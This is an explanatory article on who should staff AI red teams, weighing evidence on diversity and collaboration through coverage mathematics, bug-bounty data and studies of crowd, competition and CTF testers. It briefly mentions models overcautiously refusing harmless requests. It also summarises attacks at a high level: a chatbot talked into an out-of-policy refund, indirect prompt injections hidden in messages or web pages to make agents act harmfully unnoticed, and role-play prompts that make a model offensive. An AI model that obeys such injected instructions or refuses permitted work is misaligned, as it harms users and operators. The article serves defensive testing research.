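# Diversity of skills and backgrounds in AI red teams, and the evidence on collaborative testing

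## What an AI red team is and what is claimed for mixed, collaborating teams

An AI red team is a group of people who deliberately try to make an AI system behave harmfully or insecurely, so that its developers can fix the flaws. Anyone who does this work is a tester, whether a professional hacker, a nurse or a student. Most of the systems they attack are chatbots and image generators, which are called generative because they produce new text or pictures on request. The practice entered US government policy on October 30, 2023, when President Biden released an executive order on AI. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024), the order called on the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, to set rigorous standards for such testing.

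*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the term "red team" to a tabletop war game played by the Prussian army in the early nineteenth century, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and in the 1980s the National Security Agency used red teams to simulate attacks on classified computer systems. Few people in AI knew the term before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Less than a year later, DEF CON, a leading hacker conference, hosted what was then the largest AI red-teaming exercise.

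Companies, standards bodies and researchers now advise filling an AI red team with people who differ from one another and having them work together. This may well be right, but the advice combines several claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

### How a test runs

Suppose an online shoe shop lets its website's chatbot issue refunds, which the shop's policy allows within 30 days. A tester poses as a customer whose shoes are three months old and tells the chatbot a long story about a delayed parcel. The chatbot grants the refund. Somebody compares the answer with the policy and judges it a failure. The tester then files a report that sets out the messages, the answer, why it is wrong and how to reproduce it. In *H1 AI Red Teaming*, the company HackerOne lists wrongly issued refunds among the faults its testers find.

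That report is called a finding. It becomes a valid finding if reviewers accept it during triage, when they check and rank incoming reports. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the failure the tester was trying to cause. If the tester tried twenty such stories and five worked, the rate is 25%.

One person can do all of this, or several can divide the work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviews 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated. In some, testers only wrote prompts, while others had separate people or programs for prompting, judging and reporting. This division matters for any claim about diversity because a varied group may write the prompts while a uniform one decides which answers were harmful.

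### Why developers began to ask other people

An ordinary software bug makes a program behave differently from how its programmers intended. A security flaw lets someone reach data or functions that should be closed to them. Companies have long paid for penetration tests and bug bounties to find security flaws. In a penetration test, hired specialists get a limited time to try to break into a defined computer system. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for each valid flaw they report, though usually only the first person to report a flaw is paid. Both depend on people who know how to break into computers.

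AI red teams also look for break-ins, which could make the shoe shop's chatbot show one customer another customer's address. But the chatbot can also fail without a break-in, by insulting a customer, inventing a warranty, or refusing a harmless question. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) mentions language models so overcautious that they would not give information on buying a can of coke.

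People often disagree about whether an answer is harmful. The same survey sorted 104 research papers by the kind of risk they studied. Sixty-nine covered only harms whose definition and seriousness people dispute, such as hate speech, and nineteen covered only harms classed as unacceptable in any setting, such as leaking private information. A penetration tester has no special authority on whether a joke is hateful, and is less likely than a pharmacist to notice a wrong dose.

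So the range of testers widened. *Red Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) traces public red teaming to two roots: security work that grew out of the military and cybersecurity, and technology companies' practice of recruiting their own users to look for problems. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), a risk manager compared red teaming to moderating content on the internet, except that the testing comes before the harm. Majumdar and colleagues propose that technical staff look for weaknesses in the model, policy experts for conflicts with regulation, ethicists for clashes of values, and specialists in the field of use for damage in practice. They give reasons for this division but report no test of it.

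### The claim as its holders put it

HackerOne, which connects organisations with outside hackers who test systems by permission, makes the strongest version of the claim. Soon after the executive order, Rice, Sherrets and Prins, in *An Emerging Playbook for AI Red Teaming With HackerOne*, called a team diverse in background, experience and skills "the backbone of an effective assessment". They wrote that the best results came from a mix of curious people, people with varied experiences, and people skilled in prompting language models in live products. They also wrote that collaboration among testers is often more important than in traditional security testing. They recommended teams of 15 to 25, which they had found struck the right balance and brought in perspectives from around the world.

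The numbers Rice and colleagues give come from one engagement. A team of 18 produced 26 valid findings in the first 24 hours and more than 100 in two weeks, or about six per tester. After the first day, the pace dropped to roughly six findings a day. The easy flaws may have run out, or the testers may have put in most of their hours at the start. Rice and colleagues do not report the hours.

HackerOne's post also doesn't describe the 18 people, so readers can't tell how diverse the team was. Nor does it compare their results with those of 18 testers of similar background, 18 people working alone, or a team of five or forty with the same budget. The figures show that a group of hackers can find many problems in an AI system in two weeks, but not whether the mix of people, the cooperation or the team size contributed. HackerOne sells this service and ends the post by inviting readers to contact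 its experts. The counts may be accurate, but a buyer would still want someone else to make the comparison.

HackerOne now offers "human-led, agent-driven testing", in which AI agents run attacks at scale and human researchers confirm the results. The company stresses vetted specialists in AI security and no longer mentions a diverse team in its sales text.

NIST made a milder claim in its guidance on generative AI (AI 600-1). It wrote that the quality of red-teaming results "is related to the background and expertise of the AI red team itself", and that organisations can use "demographically and interdisciplinarily diverse" teams to identify flaws in the varying contexts where people will use the system. For best results, NIST added, the team should know the field and understand the social and cultural setting. The claim is mostly about the range of contexts in which diverse teams can find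 flaws. NIST did not write that they find more flaws per hour, or more serious ones, and it cited no experiment for the passage.

NIST also described several ways to staff an exercise. Members of the public can test a system they are likely to use, which NIST expects to be more effective in large groups. Specialists can test within their own field. Where specialists are scarce, the two groups can work together, with experts checking or rewriting prompts that the public wrote. People can also work alongside an AI system, which NIST thinks may be cheaper than using human testers alone.

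The guidance is voluntary, and its wording may change. In mid-2026, NIST's page for the *AI Risk Management Framework* still listed AI 600-1, released on July 26, 2024, but the agency was revising the parent framework. According to a notice attached to NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), one reason is that the White House, in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, told the agency to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from the framework. Removing such references would change the official advice but would not show whether it was correct.

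### How the choice of testers shapes the result

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues asked what a given choice of testers leaves out. They examined six published exercises, including OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, Microsoft's tests of Bing Chat and the DEF CON event. Some organisers picked experts by hand, others recruited a crowd online or at a live event, and others used language models as the attackers. Crowd testers typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task and tended to stay with risks where it was easy to get a bad answer, so harder areas could go completely untested. Experts pursued different risks and went into more detail.

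Feffer and colleagues conclude that the choice of team members and the resources they have can both bias what an exercise finds. The two effects are hard to separate in their cases because the experts generally had more time as well as more knowledge. Testing lasted six or seven months in two of the six exercises. None of the six gave a crowd both open-ended instructions and generous resources, which would have helped show how much of the difference came from the people and how much from the time they had.

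The instructions given to a red team can also affect its results. In a 2026 experiment, Feffer, Qian and colleagues used an AI model to generate 22,500 attacks on five language models, varying the written brief but not the attacking model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the brief contained worked examples and 14.4% when it did not, though the briefs with examples differed in other ways too, so the examples may not explain the whole difference. If a company gives its mixed team a better brief than its uniform team, the brief could therefore produce a gap in results that looks like an effect of diversity.

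"Collaboration" can also mean different things. Majumdar and colleagues call red teaming "fundamentally a team exercise", by which they mean engineers, lawyers, managers and others in an organisation thinking together about how a product could fail. In NIST's definition, testers often collaborate with the system's developers. Rice and colleagues mean testers working with other testers. A company could do any one of these well and neglect the others.

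### What "diverse" and "more issues" can mean

Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found no agreement on who should do red teaming. Some researchers want more diverse teams, while others warn that diversity won't solve every problem and that hardly anyone defines it. The survey suggests defining diversity by the risk being tested. For example, testing for failures in rarely supported languages requires people who speak them. At least four kinds of difference need to be distinguished.

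- **Security skill** is knowledge of how to attack computer systems. A tester who has it may get the shoe shop's chatbot to reveal someone else's order. The skill is itself divided: according to a review described in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025), none of the papers on conventional cyber red teams reported an attack on an AI component, while AI red teams did not report scanning or analysing the vulnerabilities of the software around the model.
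- **Domain knowledge** is professional knowledge of the field where the AI is in use, and a person who has it is a domain expert. A consumer lawyer may see that the chatbot's refund terms are illegal in the customer's country.
- **Group identity** covers such things as age, sex, ethnicity and disability. An older tester may notice that the chatbot talks down to customers who mention their age.
- **Language and culture** can differ within any profession or age group. A Polish speaker may find the chatbot courteous in English and rude in Polish.

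One person can bring several of these kinds of difference to a team. If a team does better after a Nigerian cardiologist who speaks Hausa joins it, the improvement alone is not enough to tell which of those differences helped.

The phrase "more issues" is equally vague. Suppose the shoe shop lists five types of risk (wrong refunds, leaked data, insults, false product claims, and poor service in other languages) and hires two teams for a week each. The numbers in this example are invented.

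| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 100 | 40 |
| Distinct flaws | 8 | 15 |
| Gravest flaw | A refund outside the policy | Customers' home addresses revealed |
| Risk types reached, of five | 1 | 4 |

Team A has more reports because it found a few refund tricks and kept rewording them. This can happen under real rules. When several methods trigger the same underlying safety problem, HackerOne pays for each new variation, because the customer wants to know every route to it. An ordinary bug bounty usually pays nothing for a flaw that someone else has already reported. A hundred valid findings could therefore come from a hundred separate flaws or from a dozen, and Rice and colleagues do not say how many separate flaws their 18 testers found.

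The bottom row of the table measures coverage, the share of a system's flaws, or of a list of risk types, that testing has reached. Nobody knows how many flaws a system has, so in practice coverage is measured against a list that somebody has to write. Feffer, Qian and colleagues therefore call coverage largely "a design decision, not a discovery". An exercise cannot certify the absence of harms that testers were not instructed to look for. Attack success rate does not measure coverage. A tester who repeats one reliable trick can score close to 100% while discovering a single flaw, and the rate counts trivial and dangerous failures equally.

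Four kinds of difference and four meanings of "more" make at least sixteen possible claims, and a result on one does not carry over to the others. If security specialists file more valid reports than lay testers, that does not show that a team drawn from several countries will find more serious flaws. If people of different ages disagree about which answers are offensive, the verdict depends on who judges, but a mixed-age panel might still be no better at provoking those answers. A varied group may also outperform a uniform one without its members ever communicating. In that case the gain comes from pooling their reports, and the claim about collaboration is still untested.

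## Why testers who differ may find more distinct flaws

A second tester helps only by finding flaws that the first one missed. If the two are good at the same things, many of the second one's reports will be duplicates of the first's. Basic probability is enough to work out how much a mixed team could gain just by pooling its members' reports.

### The coverage formula

Let p(i,j) be the chance that tester i finds flaw j in the time available. The tester then misses it with chance 1 − p(i,j). If the testers work independently, the chance that all of them miss flaw j is the product of their separate chances of missing it. In every other case the team finds the flaw. Adding this up over all the flaws gives the number of distinct flaws the team should find on average:

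Expected distinct flaws = Σⱼ [1 − Πᵢ (1 − p(i,j))]

Here Πᵢ means multiplying over the testers and Σⱼ means adding over the flaws.

Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot has ten flaws. Five are security flaws (type A), such as revealing another customer's order, and five are false statements about consumer law (type B). The shop can hire security specialists or lawyers. Each has a 0.5 chance of finding a given flaw in their own field and a 0.1 chance of finding a given flaw in the other, so a tester working alone would find three flaws on average. These numbers are invented.

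Two A-specialists both miss a given A flaw with chance 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so at least one finds it with chance 0.75. They both miss a given B flaw with chance 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so at least one finds it with chance 0.19. With five flaws of each type, they should find 5 × 0.75 + 5 × 0.19 = 4.70 flaws on average.

If the shop swaps one of them for a B-specialist, then for every flaw, one tester has a 0.5 chance of missing it and the other has a 0.9 chance. The chance that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, so the pair has a 0.55 chance of finding each flaw and finds 5.5 of the ten on average. Both pairs file six reports on average, but the mixed pair finds more distinct flaws because only 0.5 of its reports are duplicates, compared with 1.3 for the two A-specialists.

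The shop could get the same improvement by hiring more skilled testers. Two stronger A-specialists, who each have a 0.7 chance of finding an A flaw and still a 0.1 chance of finding a B flaw, would find an expected 5 × 0.91 + 5 × 0.19 = 5.50 distinct flaws. Greater skill can therefore replace variety in a team of two, but it no longer does in a team of four.

| Team | Chance of finding an A flaw | Chance of finding a B flaw | Reports, with duplicates | Distinct flaws |
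|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two A-specialists | 0.75 | 0.19 | 6 | 4.70 |
| One A- and one B-specialist | 0.55 | 0.55 | 6 | 5.50 |
| Two stronger A-specialists | 0.91 | 0.19 | 8 | 5.50 |
| Four stronger A-specialists | 0.99 | 0.34 | 16 | 6.68 |
| Two A- and two B-specialists | 0.80 | 0.80 | 12 | 7.98 |

Four stronger A-specialists find almost all the A flaws, and the third and fourth mostly report flaws that others have already found. The shop would need nine of them to find more distinct flaws than the four ordinary specialists in the bottom row. But it can have both skill and variety. Two stronger A-specialists and two equally strong B-specialists would find 9.27 distinct flaws on average.

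Pairs with equal averages can also carry different risks. If finding one flaw doesn't affect the chance of finding another, the two stronger A-specialists miss all five B flaws in 35% of exercises, while the mixed pair misses them all in 2%. A shop that mainly fears a lawsuit would not consider the two pairs equally good.

A tester with different skills can be the better addition even if they find fewer flaws alone. Suppose the only lawyer available finds B flaws with chance 0.4. Working alone, this lawyer would find 2.5 flaws on average, compared with 3 for another A-specialist. But adding the lawyer raises the pair's expected total to 5.05, while adding another A-specialist raises it to only 4.70. If the lawyer's chance is 0.3, the pair's total drops to 4.60, and the shop should take the second A-specialist. A shop that hired whichever candidate found more flaws alone would choose the wrong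 person in the first case.

*Ability and Diversity of Skills* (Geller and Misiurewicz, 2023) studies problem solving in general by multiplying chances of failure in the same way. Geller and Misiurewicz compared two-person teams whose members each had two skills at half strength. Teams with less overlap did better, except on the easiest problems. In another example, ability mattered more on easy problems and diversity on hard ones. They call the model crude and do not claim to know how well it fits real teams.

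### When two people miss the same things

Software engineers worked on the same mathematics in the 1980s for a different purpose. Some makers of aircraft and railway signals have several teams write the same program separately, so that one version can make up for another's mistake. If either of two versions can trigger a safety shutdown, the system fails to shut down only when both versions fail. A version that fails on an input corresponds to a tester who misses a flaw.

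*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) recounts how John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently, as engineers had hoped. They ran 27 versions on a million test cases, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Even so, systems that needed two of three versions to be right were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions, though some trios were considerably worse than some single versions.

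Eckhardt and Lee had proposed an explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for almost everyone. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. Two versions written without any contact both fail on that input with chance θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this comes to

(average of θ)² + variance of θ

where the variance measures how much difficulty differs from one input to the next. It is never negative, so keeping the teams apart is not enough to make their failures independent. Littlewood and colleagues give a toy example in which a version fails on 0.58% of inputs. Independence would put joint failure at about 0.003%, but the true figure is 0.37%, more than a hundred times higher.

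Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to teams that use different methods. If the methods have difficulties θA and θB, the chance that both versions fail is

(average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance is positive if the same inputs are hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. When it is negative, the pair does better than it would if the two methods failed independently.

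The shoe shop's numbers fit this exactly. Each ordinary specialist misses a flaw with an average chance of 0.7. With no covariance, two specialists would both miss 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 of the flaws, so together they would find 5.10 of the ten. Two A-specialists have a covariance of +0.04, so they both miss 0.53 of the flaws and find 4.70. The mixed pair has a covariance of −0.04, so they both miss 0.45 and find 5.50. The whole benefit of variety comes from the covariance. An organiser could in principle estimate it by giving candidates a system with planted flaws and comparing which ones each missed.

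Littlewood and Miller also proved that if three equally good methods are available for five versions, a 2–2–1 split beats a 3–1–1 split. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a method that is different but much less reliable can make the pair worse, as the weaker lawyer did. They also warn that the proof covers systems in which one success is enough. Where two out of three versions must agree, one can construct cases in which varied methods do worse than a single one. Finding a flaw takes only one success, but a panel of reviewers that accepts findings by majority vote needs most of its members to agree, so the argument for mixed testers doesn't automatically apply to mixed reviewers.

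### Does diversity beat ability?

The best-known mathematical argument for diverse teams is different and more disputed. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants and must choose between hiring 20 of the top scorers and hiring 20 people at random. They simulated the choice with simple computer programs that searched a circle of 2,000 points for the highest one. Each point had a random height between 0 and 100. Each program had three step lengths between 1 and 12, and moved forward whenever one of its steps led to a higher point. In a group, each program started where the last one had stopped, until none could reach a higher point.

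Groups of the ten best programs reached an average height of 92.56, and groups of ten chosen at random reached 94.53. The best programs tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in the same places. Hong and Page summed this up as "diversity trumps ability". However, in one run they report in detail, the best single program scored 87.3 and the worst 84.3, so programs chosen at random were individually almost as good as the best ones. If AI testers differ in ability by much more than that, choosing a team at random sacrifices more individual ability.

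Hong and Page added a theorem, with four conditions:

- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For any solution other than the best, at least one solver can improve on it.
- One solver is better on average than all the others.

They wrote that under these conditions, for some group sizes, solvers drawn at random outperform the same number of top performers from a larger random draw.

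In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized both the theorem and the simulation. She showed that the theorem is false as stated, because it fails if two solutions can have equal value, and argued that it is trivial once repaired. Hong and Page draw solvers at random from a pool, and the same solver can be drawn more than once. With six solvers in the pool, a group of fifty random draws will almost certainly include all six, who by assumption always succeed together. The best fifty of 10,000 draws will all be copies of the single best solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares the whole pool with one individual, and has no bearing on an employer choosing among real applicants, who can't be copied.

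When Thompson reran the simulation, random groups beat the best performers. But groups whose members were as different as possible, by Hong and Page's measure, did worse than the typical random group. She concluded that randomness, not diversity, had produced the result.

Kuehn (2017), in *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy*, called her criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but found considerable value in the point about randomness. Grim, Singer and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, accepted that the theorem needs an extra condition about ties but disputed the role of randomness. Hong and Page's measure compares steps position by position, so (5, 6, 9) and (9, 5, 6) count as completely different although they contain the same three steps. Grim and colleagues instead built groups that covered as many different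 steps as possible, and those groups significantly outperformed random ones.

That makes coverage the likelier explanation, as in the shoe shop. But Grim and colleagues also found that random groups don't always win, which matters for hiring. On Hong and Page's random landscapes, success on one landscape doesn't predict success on the next, so the "best" programs were just lucky. When Grim and colleagues smoothed the landscapes by giving neighbouring points similar heights, skill carried over from one landscape to another. Once the landscapes were smooth enough, the best performers beat the random groups, though only slightly (0.760 against 0.756 at one setting). Random groups came out ahead again when they had a wider range of step lengths to draw on.

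If someone who broke last year's chatbot is likely to break this year's, a good record is worth paying for when hiring testers for an AI red team.

Some critics distrust the models. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) revises the assumptions and derives the theorem "Ability trumps diversity". *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, based on a replication of Hong and Page's models, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that the models give no reliable evidence of when. According to *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?*, Krause and colleagues tested the prediction with people and confirmed it when participants estimated the number of marbles in a jar, but not when they worked on an abstract statistical problem.

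The case for mixed red teams does not need Hong and Page's theorem, because the coverage formula describes red teaming more directly and with fewer assumptions. Members of a red team look for many different flaws and can combine their lists, whereas Hong and Page's solvers look for one best answer and each has to improve on the previous solver's work.

### What newcomers add to a bug bounty

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, analysed the rewards paid by 35 public bug bounty programmes on HackerOne. Within a single programme, individual researchers soon slowed down. On the fitted curve, researchers found a fourth bug about 28% as often as a second, and the ratio was the same for any other doubling. Researchers' accumulated rewards grew as they went on, but not fast enough to make up for the falling odds. Programmes with twice as many researchers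 had about 2.1 times as many rewarded bugs.

Maillart and colleagues take this as support for a theory by Brady and colleagues that each person's combination of skills and mindset leads them to test the software under conditions nobody else creates. Once people have found the bugs their own approach can reach, further bugs become much harder for them to find, while a newcomer with a different approach starts afresh. Maillart and colleagues advise bounty programmes to put resources into recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well. They criticise Uber's 2016 programme, which served partly to pick out hackers for permanent jobs, for treating researchers as substitutes when they are complements.

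This is suggestive, but the data have other possible explanations. Maillart and colleagues had no measure of anyone's skills, background or hours. Security researchers also had a good reason to leave a programme before they ran out of ideas, because new programmes offered easier bugs. In the simplest of the paper's statistical models, each programme launched in a given month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one.

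The growth figure is also odd, because it has twice as many researchers finding more than twice as many bugs. If the set of flaws is fixed, the coverage formula implies that each additional tester recruited at random adds less on average than the one before, since fewer flaws are left. Larger programmes probably differ in other ways, such as having more software to attack or paying better.

### Estimating what nobody has found

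The shoe shop example fixed the number of flaws at ten. A real organiser doesn't know the total, but can estimate it from the overlap between testers, using capture-recapture. To estimate a fish population, ecologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and fish again. If most of the second catch carry marks, few fish are left uncaught. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software inspection, where each inspector's findings count as one catch.

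Suppose one tester finds 20 flaws and another finds 15, with 10 on both lists. The second tester found half of the first tester's flaws. If that tester also found half of all flaws, the system has 30. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap, here 20 × 15 / 10. The two testers have found 25 distinct flaws, so about five remain. If only three flaws were on both lists, the estimate would be 20 × 15 / 3 = 100, with 68 still to find.

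*Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) points out that this simple estimator is biased for small samples. A common alternative, Chapman's estimator, adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 29.5 in the first case and 83 in the second.

With more than two testers, the number of flaws found only once helps estimate what remains to be found. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) gives an example in which six batches of crowd reports contained 12 distinct bugs, seven of which appeared in only one batch, and the method estimated a total of 24. *STADS* (2018) uses a related calculation for automated software testing. It estimates the chance that the next test will reveal something new by dividing the number of discoveries seen exactly once by the number of tests. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) tried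 a similar ratio on a simulated population of 20 equally common bugs. After 25 encounters, the estimate averaged 0.293 and the true chance averaged 0.277.

The two-list capture-recapture formula would mislead an organiser who used it to check whether a mixed team had done a more complete job. It assumes that the second tester is equally likely to find a flaw whether or not the first tester found it. If the shoe shop had 100 flaws, half of each type, each ordinary specialist would find 30. Two A-specialists would have 13 flaws in common, which gives an estimated total of 69. The mixed pair would have only five in common, which gives 180. The organiser would conclude that the mixed pair had missed 125 flaws and the A-specialists only 22, although the mixed pair had found more, 55 against 47. Some models in the crowdtesting work let the chance of detection vary between bugs and between workers,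 which is the right kind of correction.

Reviewers also have to decide when two reports describe the same flaw. If they count two wordings of one refund trick as separate flaws, the overlap shrinks and the estimate rises. Ecologists who identify animals from genetic samples have the same problem. When a laboratory error creates a "ghost" animal that never appears in another sample, the population looks larger than it is.

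### Where the argument fails

If p(i,j) is zero for every tester on a team, the team is certain to miss the flaw, and adding more such testers won't help. Suppose the shoe shop's chatbot has five more flaws that appear only in Polish, and nobody on the team speaks Polish. Every team in the table would find as many flaws as before, and capture-recapture would not reveal the missing ones, because they are on nobody's list. Hong and Page exclude this situation by assuming that someone can always improve on a wrong answer.

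Testers can also differ in ways that don't affect which flaws they find. Two A-specialists of different ages and nationalities still find 4.70 flaws on average if they attack the chatbot in the same way. Hong and Page's argument is only about what they call functional diversity, meaning differences in how people represent a problem and try to solve it. They find it plausible that race, gender, age and geography influence this, but they don't show this in their model, and they warn that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and more trouble communicating. Researchers have to measure whether a tester's identity changes the chance of finding a particular flaw.

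Testers with different skills lose the benefit of those differences if they copy each other. If the B-specialist spends the week repeating the A-specialist's attacks and finds nothing new, the mixed pair's total falls from 5.50 to 3. Testers who have never met may also overlap, though less, if they learned from the same guide. But a colleague's hint could raise a tester's chance of finding a flaw from 0.1 to 0.4. The formula doesn't establish whether the gain from hints outweighs the loss from overlap, and working in groups brings other losses.

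One outstanding tester can leave the rest of the team little to add. A tester with a 0.95 chance of finding each flaw would, working alone, find 9.5 of the ten on average, more than the mixed team of four. Adding a specialist in either A or B raises that only to 9.65. In Maillart and colleagues' data, a few bounty hunters likewise earned far more rewards per programme than most. A company that can recognise such a person in advance should hire them first and consider variety afterwards. If it can't, a mixed team protects it against relying entirely on the wrong specialism.

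## What security specialists, domain experts and lay testers each find

In two large AI red-teaming exercises, about 50 people made more than three-quarters of the attacks. It would make sense for a developer to recruit only people like them if they were also the most skilled testers and the others found nothing new, but a count of attacks can't establish either point.

### How much a few testers produce

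*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the older exercise, which took place before ChatGPT appeared. The AI company Anthropic recruited 324 American crowdworkers, people who do small paid jobs online, to make its chatbots say harmful things. The workers chose their own topics and made 38,961 attacks, with about 50 of them making roughly 80% of the total.

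Some workers were clearly better than others at drawing out harmful answers, judging by an automatic score of the chatbots' replies. But getting many harmful answers did not always mean good work. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for each set of five conversations, so they earned more per hour by working quickly. Some asked for one insult after another, changing only the target and the insult's first letter.

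Even a crowd of this size missed some kinds of attack. Nobody tried to get the chatbots to write harmful computer code, although the chatbots had been trained on code. Ganguli and colleagues thought that more domain experts might have produced such attacks. In informal tests, Anthropic's own researchers found that one type of model turned offensive when they told it to play a malevolent character. The crowd's data contained no attacks of this kind.

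The other exercise was a public competition with a $40,000 prize pool, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* The 464 participants attacked AI agents, systems that carry out tasks for a user with tools such as email or a code editor. They hid instructions in something the agent would read, such as a message or a web page, to make the agent do harm without the user noticing. Of their 271,588 attempts on 13 models, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded.

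A few people made most of the contributions, a pattern Dziemian and colleagues call a Pareto distribution. The top 50 users made about 88% of all attempts and the same share of successful ones. They averaged roughly 4,800 attempts and 150 successes each, compared with 79 attempts and 2.5 successes for the other 414 users.

Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. Persistence would explain the figures just as well. If the same 50 people led both rankings, they succeeded about once in 31 attempts, like everyone else, and tried sixty times as often. But they may have chosen harder models, in which case matching everyone else's success rate would have taken more skill.

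Attacks that people could reuse are better evidence of skill. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of the groups each came from a single user. The largest group came from one person and worked in 21 of the competition's 41 scenarios, on nine models. It contained 63 successful attacks, but these were one discovery with small changes of wording.

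In the competition, attack success rate showed no clear correlation with the number of people who attacked a model. Dziemian and colleagues made this comparison to check that the weak models had not just attracted more attention. Most models had between 130 and 160 attackers, and the study did not compare small teams with large ones, so the result is not evidence that extra testers add nothing.

### What a contest shows about individual skill

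In September 2025, HackerOne and the training company Hack The Box ran a ten-day capture-the-flag contest, in which players solve security challenges and prove it by submitting a secret string, the flag. Most challenges involved getting a chatbot to reveal protected information, and two involved getting it to make a wrong decision, such as giving a support ticket too high a priority. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports that 504 people registered, 217 solved at least one challenge and 72 solved all 11.

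Bozdemir and Bertollo describe a split between an elite and many players who solved very little. In *Inside the AI Red Teaming CTF*, a shorter account, they call this a skills gap that training and better challenge design could help to close. In their data, however, the median active player solved 10 of the 11 challenges, and the 93 who solved fewer than ten averaged about five. The 287 registrants who solved nothing may include many who never took part. Among the active players, 158 solved their first challenge within an hour of opening one.

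The main gap between players appeared at the final challenge, which took several steps. Of the 123 players who solved the other ten challenges, 72 also solved this one. Of the other 94 players, half tried it and two succeeded. Performance on the easier challenges therefore predicted performance on the hardest, which matters to anyone who wants to pick testers through a contest. In Hong and Page's simulation, by contrast, the best performers on one problem had no advantage on the next.

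The prediction applies only to getting round a chatbot's restrictions, though, because all 11 challenges rewarded that skill. A player who did well at ten of them might be no good at spotting bad medical advice. The data also contained no personal information, so they can't show whether the 72 were professional hackers, students or pharmacists. The paper uses "players" and "teams" for the same 217 entrants, so it isn't entirely clear how many people produced each result.

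### Borrowing security skill from an AI assistant

A tester who lacks security skills may be able to get some help from an AI system. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) studied 41 of the 95 players in a 24-hour university contest, most of them undergraduates, and recorded their conversations with an AI assistant. The players worked on ordinary security challenges, such as breaking a cipher or attacking a website. None of the targets was an AI system, so the results apply to AI red teaming only by analogy.

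Among players who reported a lot of AI skill but little contest skill, 64% reached intermediate to high scores. Among those who reported neither skill, 85% solved at most one challenge. The highest scorers generally had both skills.

This is limited evidence because the groups were small. The smallest groups that could produce those percentages have 11 and 13 members, and with only 41 people in the study, the real groups can't have been much larger. The players rated their own knowledge of security, while "AI expertise" meant the number of security challenges they had already solved with AI. Players counted as highly skilled if they had solved more than five, so the people behind the 64% had experience with security challenges as well as with chatbots, and some of their advantage may have come from that practice.

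The conversations show more about why knowledge helped. Strong players told the assistant what they suspected and gave it the error messages that mattered. One high-scoring team, for example, pointed out that a server seemed to be delaying its replies on purpose. Weaker players often pasted in the whole challenge and asked for a solution. On hard challenges, they could spend a long time refining an approach that was wrong from the start. Some submitted the same request repeatedly, which worked less often than novices' attempts in general.

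One complete beginner did much better by asking the assistant to explain things and using the explanations in the next request, and had the second-highest score among players with no experience. Knowledge also mattered within teams. On one team of three, the member with the most security knowledge earned 60% of the points, despite having attended only one earlier contest.

Tang and colleagues also ran AI agents on the same challenges without human help. The best agent's score would have placed second among the human teams. Agents generally did better than people, for example at cryptography, but people did better at reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates). People may therefore solve some problems that agents miss, even where agents are stronger overall.

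If the same pattern holds when the target is an AI system, a pharmacist could supply the knowledge of drugs and leave the technical side of an attack to an assistant. Tang and colleagues did not test this, but their players' experience suggests that the pharmacist would still need to understand the attack well enough to notice when the assistant made a mistake.

### What professional knowledge adds

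Finding a flaw means provoking a bad answer and recognising that it is bad. Professionals may be better at either step, but most studies of expert red teams don't separate the two.

The second step, judging the answers, had already caused trouble in Anthropic's 2022 exercise. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making bombs or illegal drugs. Ganguli and colleagues point out that judging the answers to such requests takes knowledge of weapons or chemistry, and they did not know whether the workers had it. People also disagreed about which attacks had worked across the exercise as a whole. Three reviewers rated the success of each attack in a sample of the conversations, and the agreement between their ratings and the attacker's own was 0.32, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

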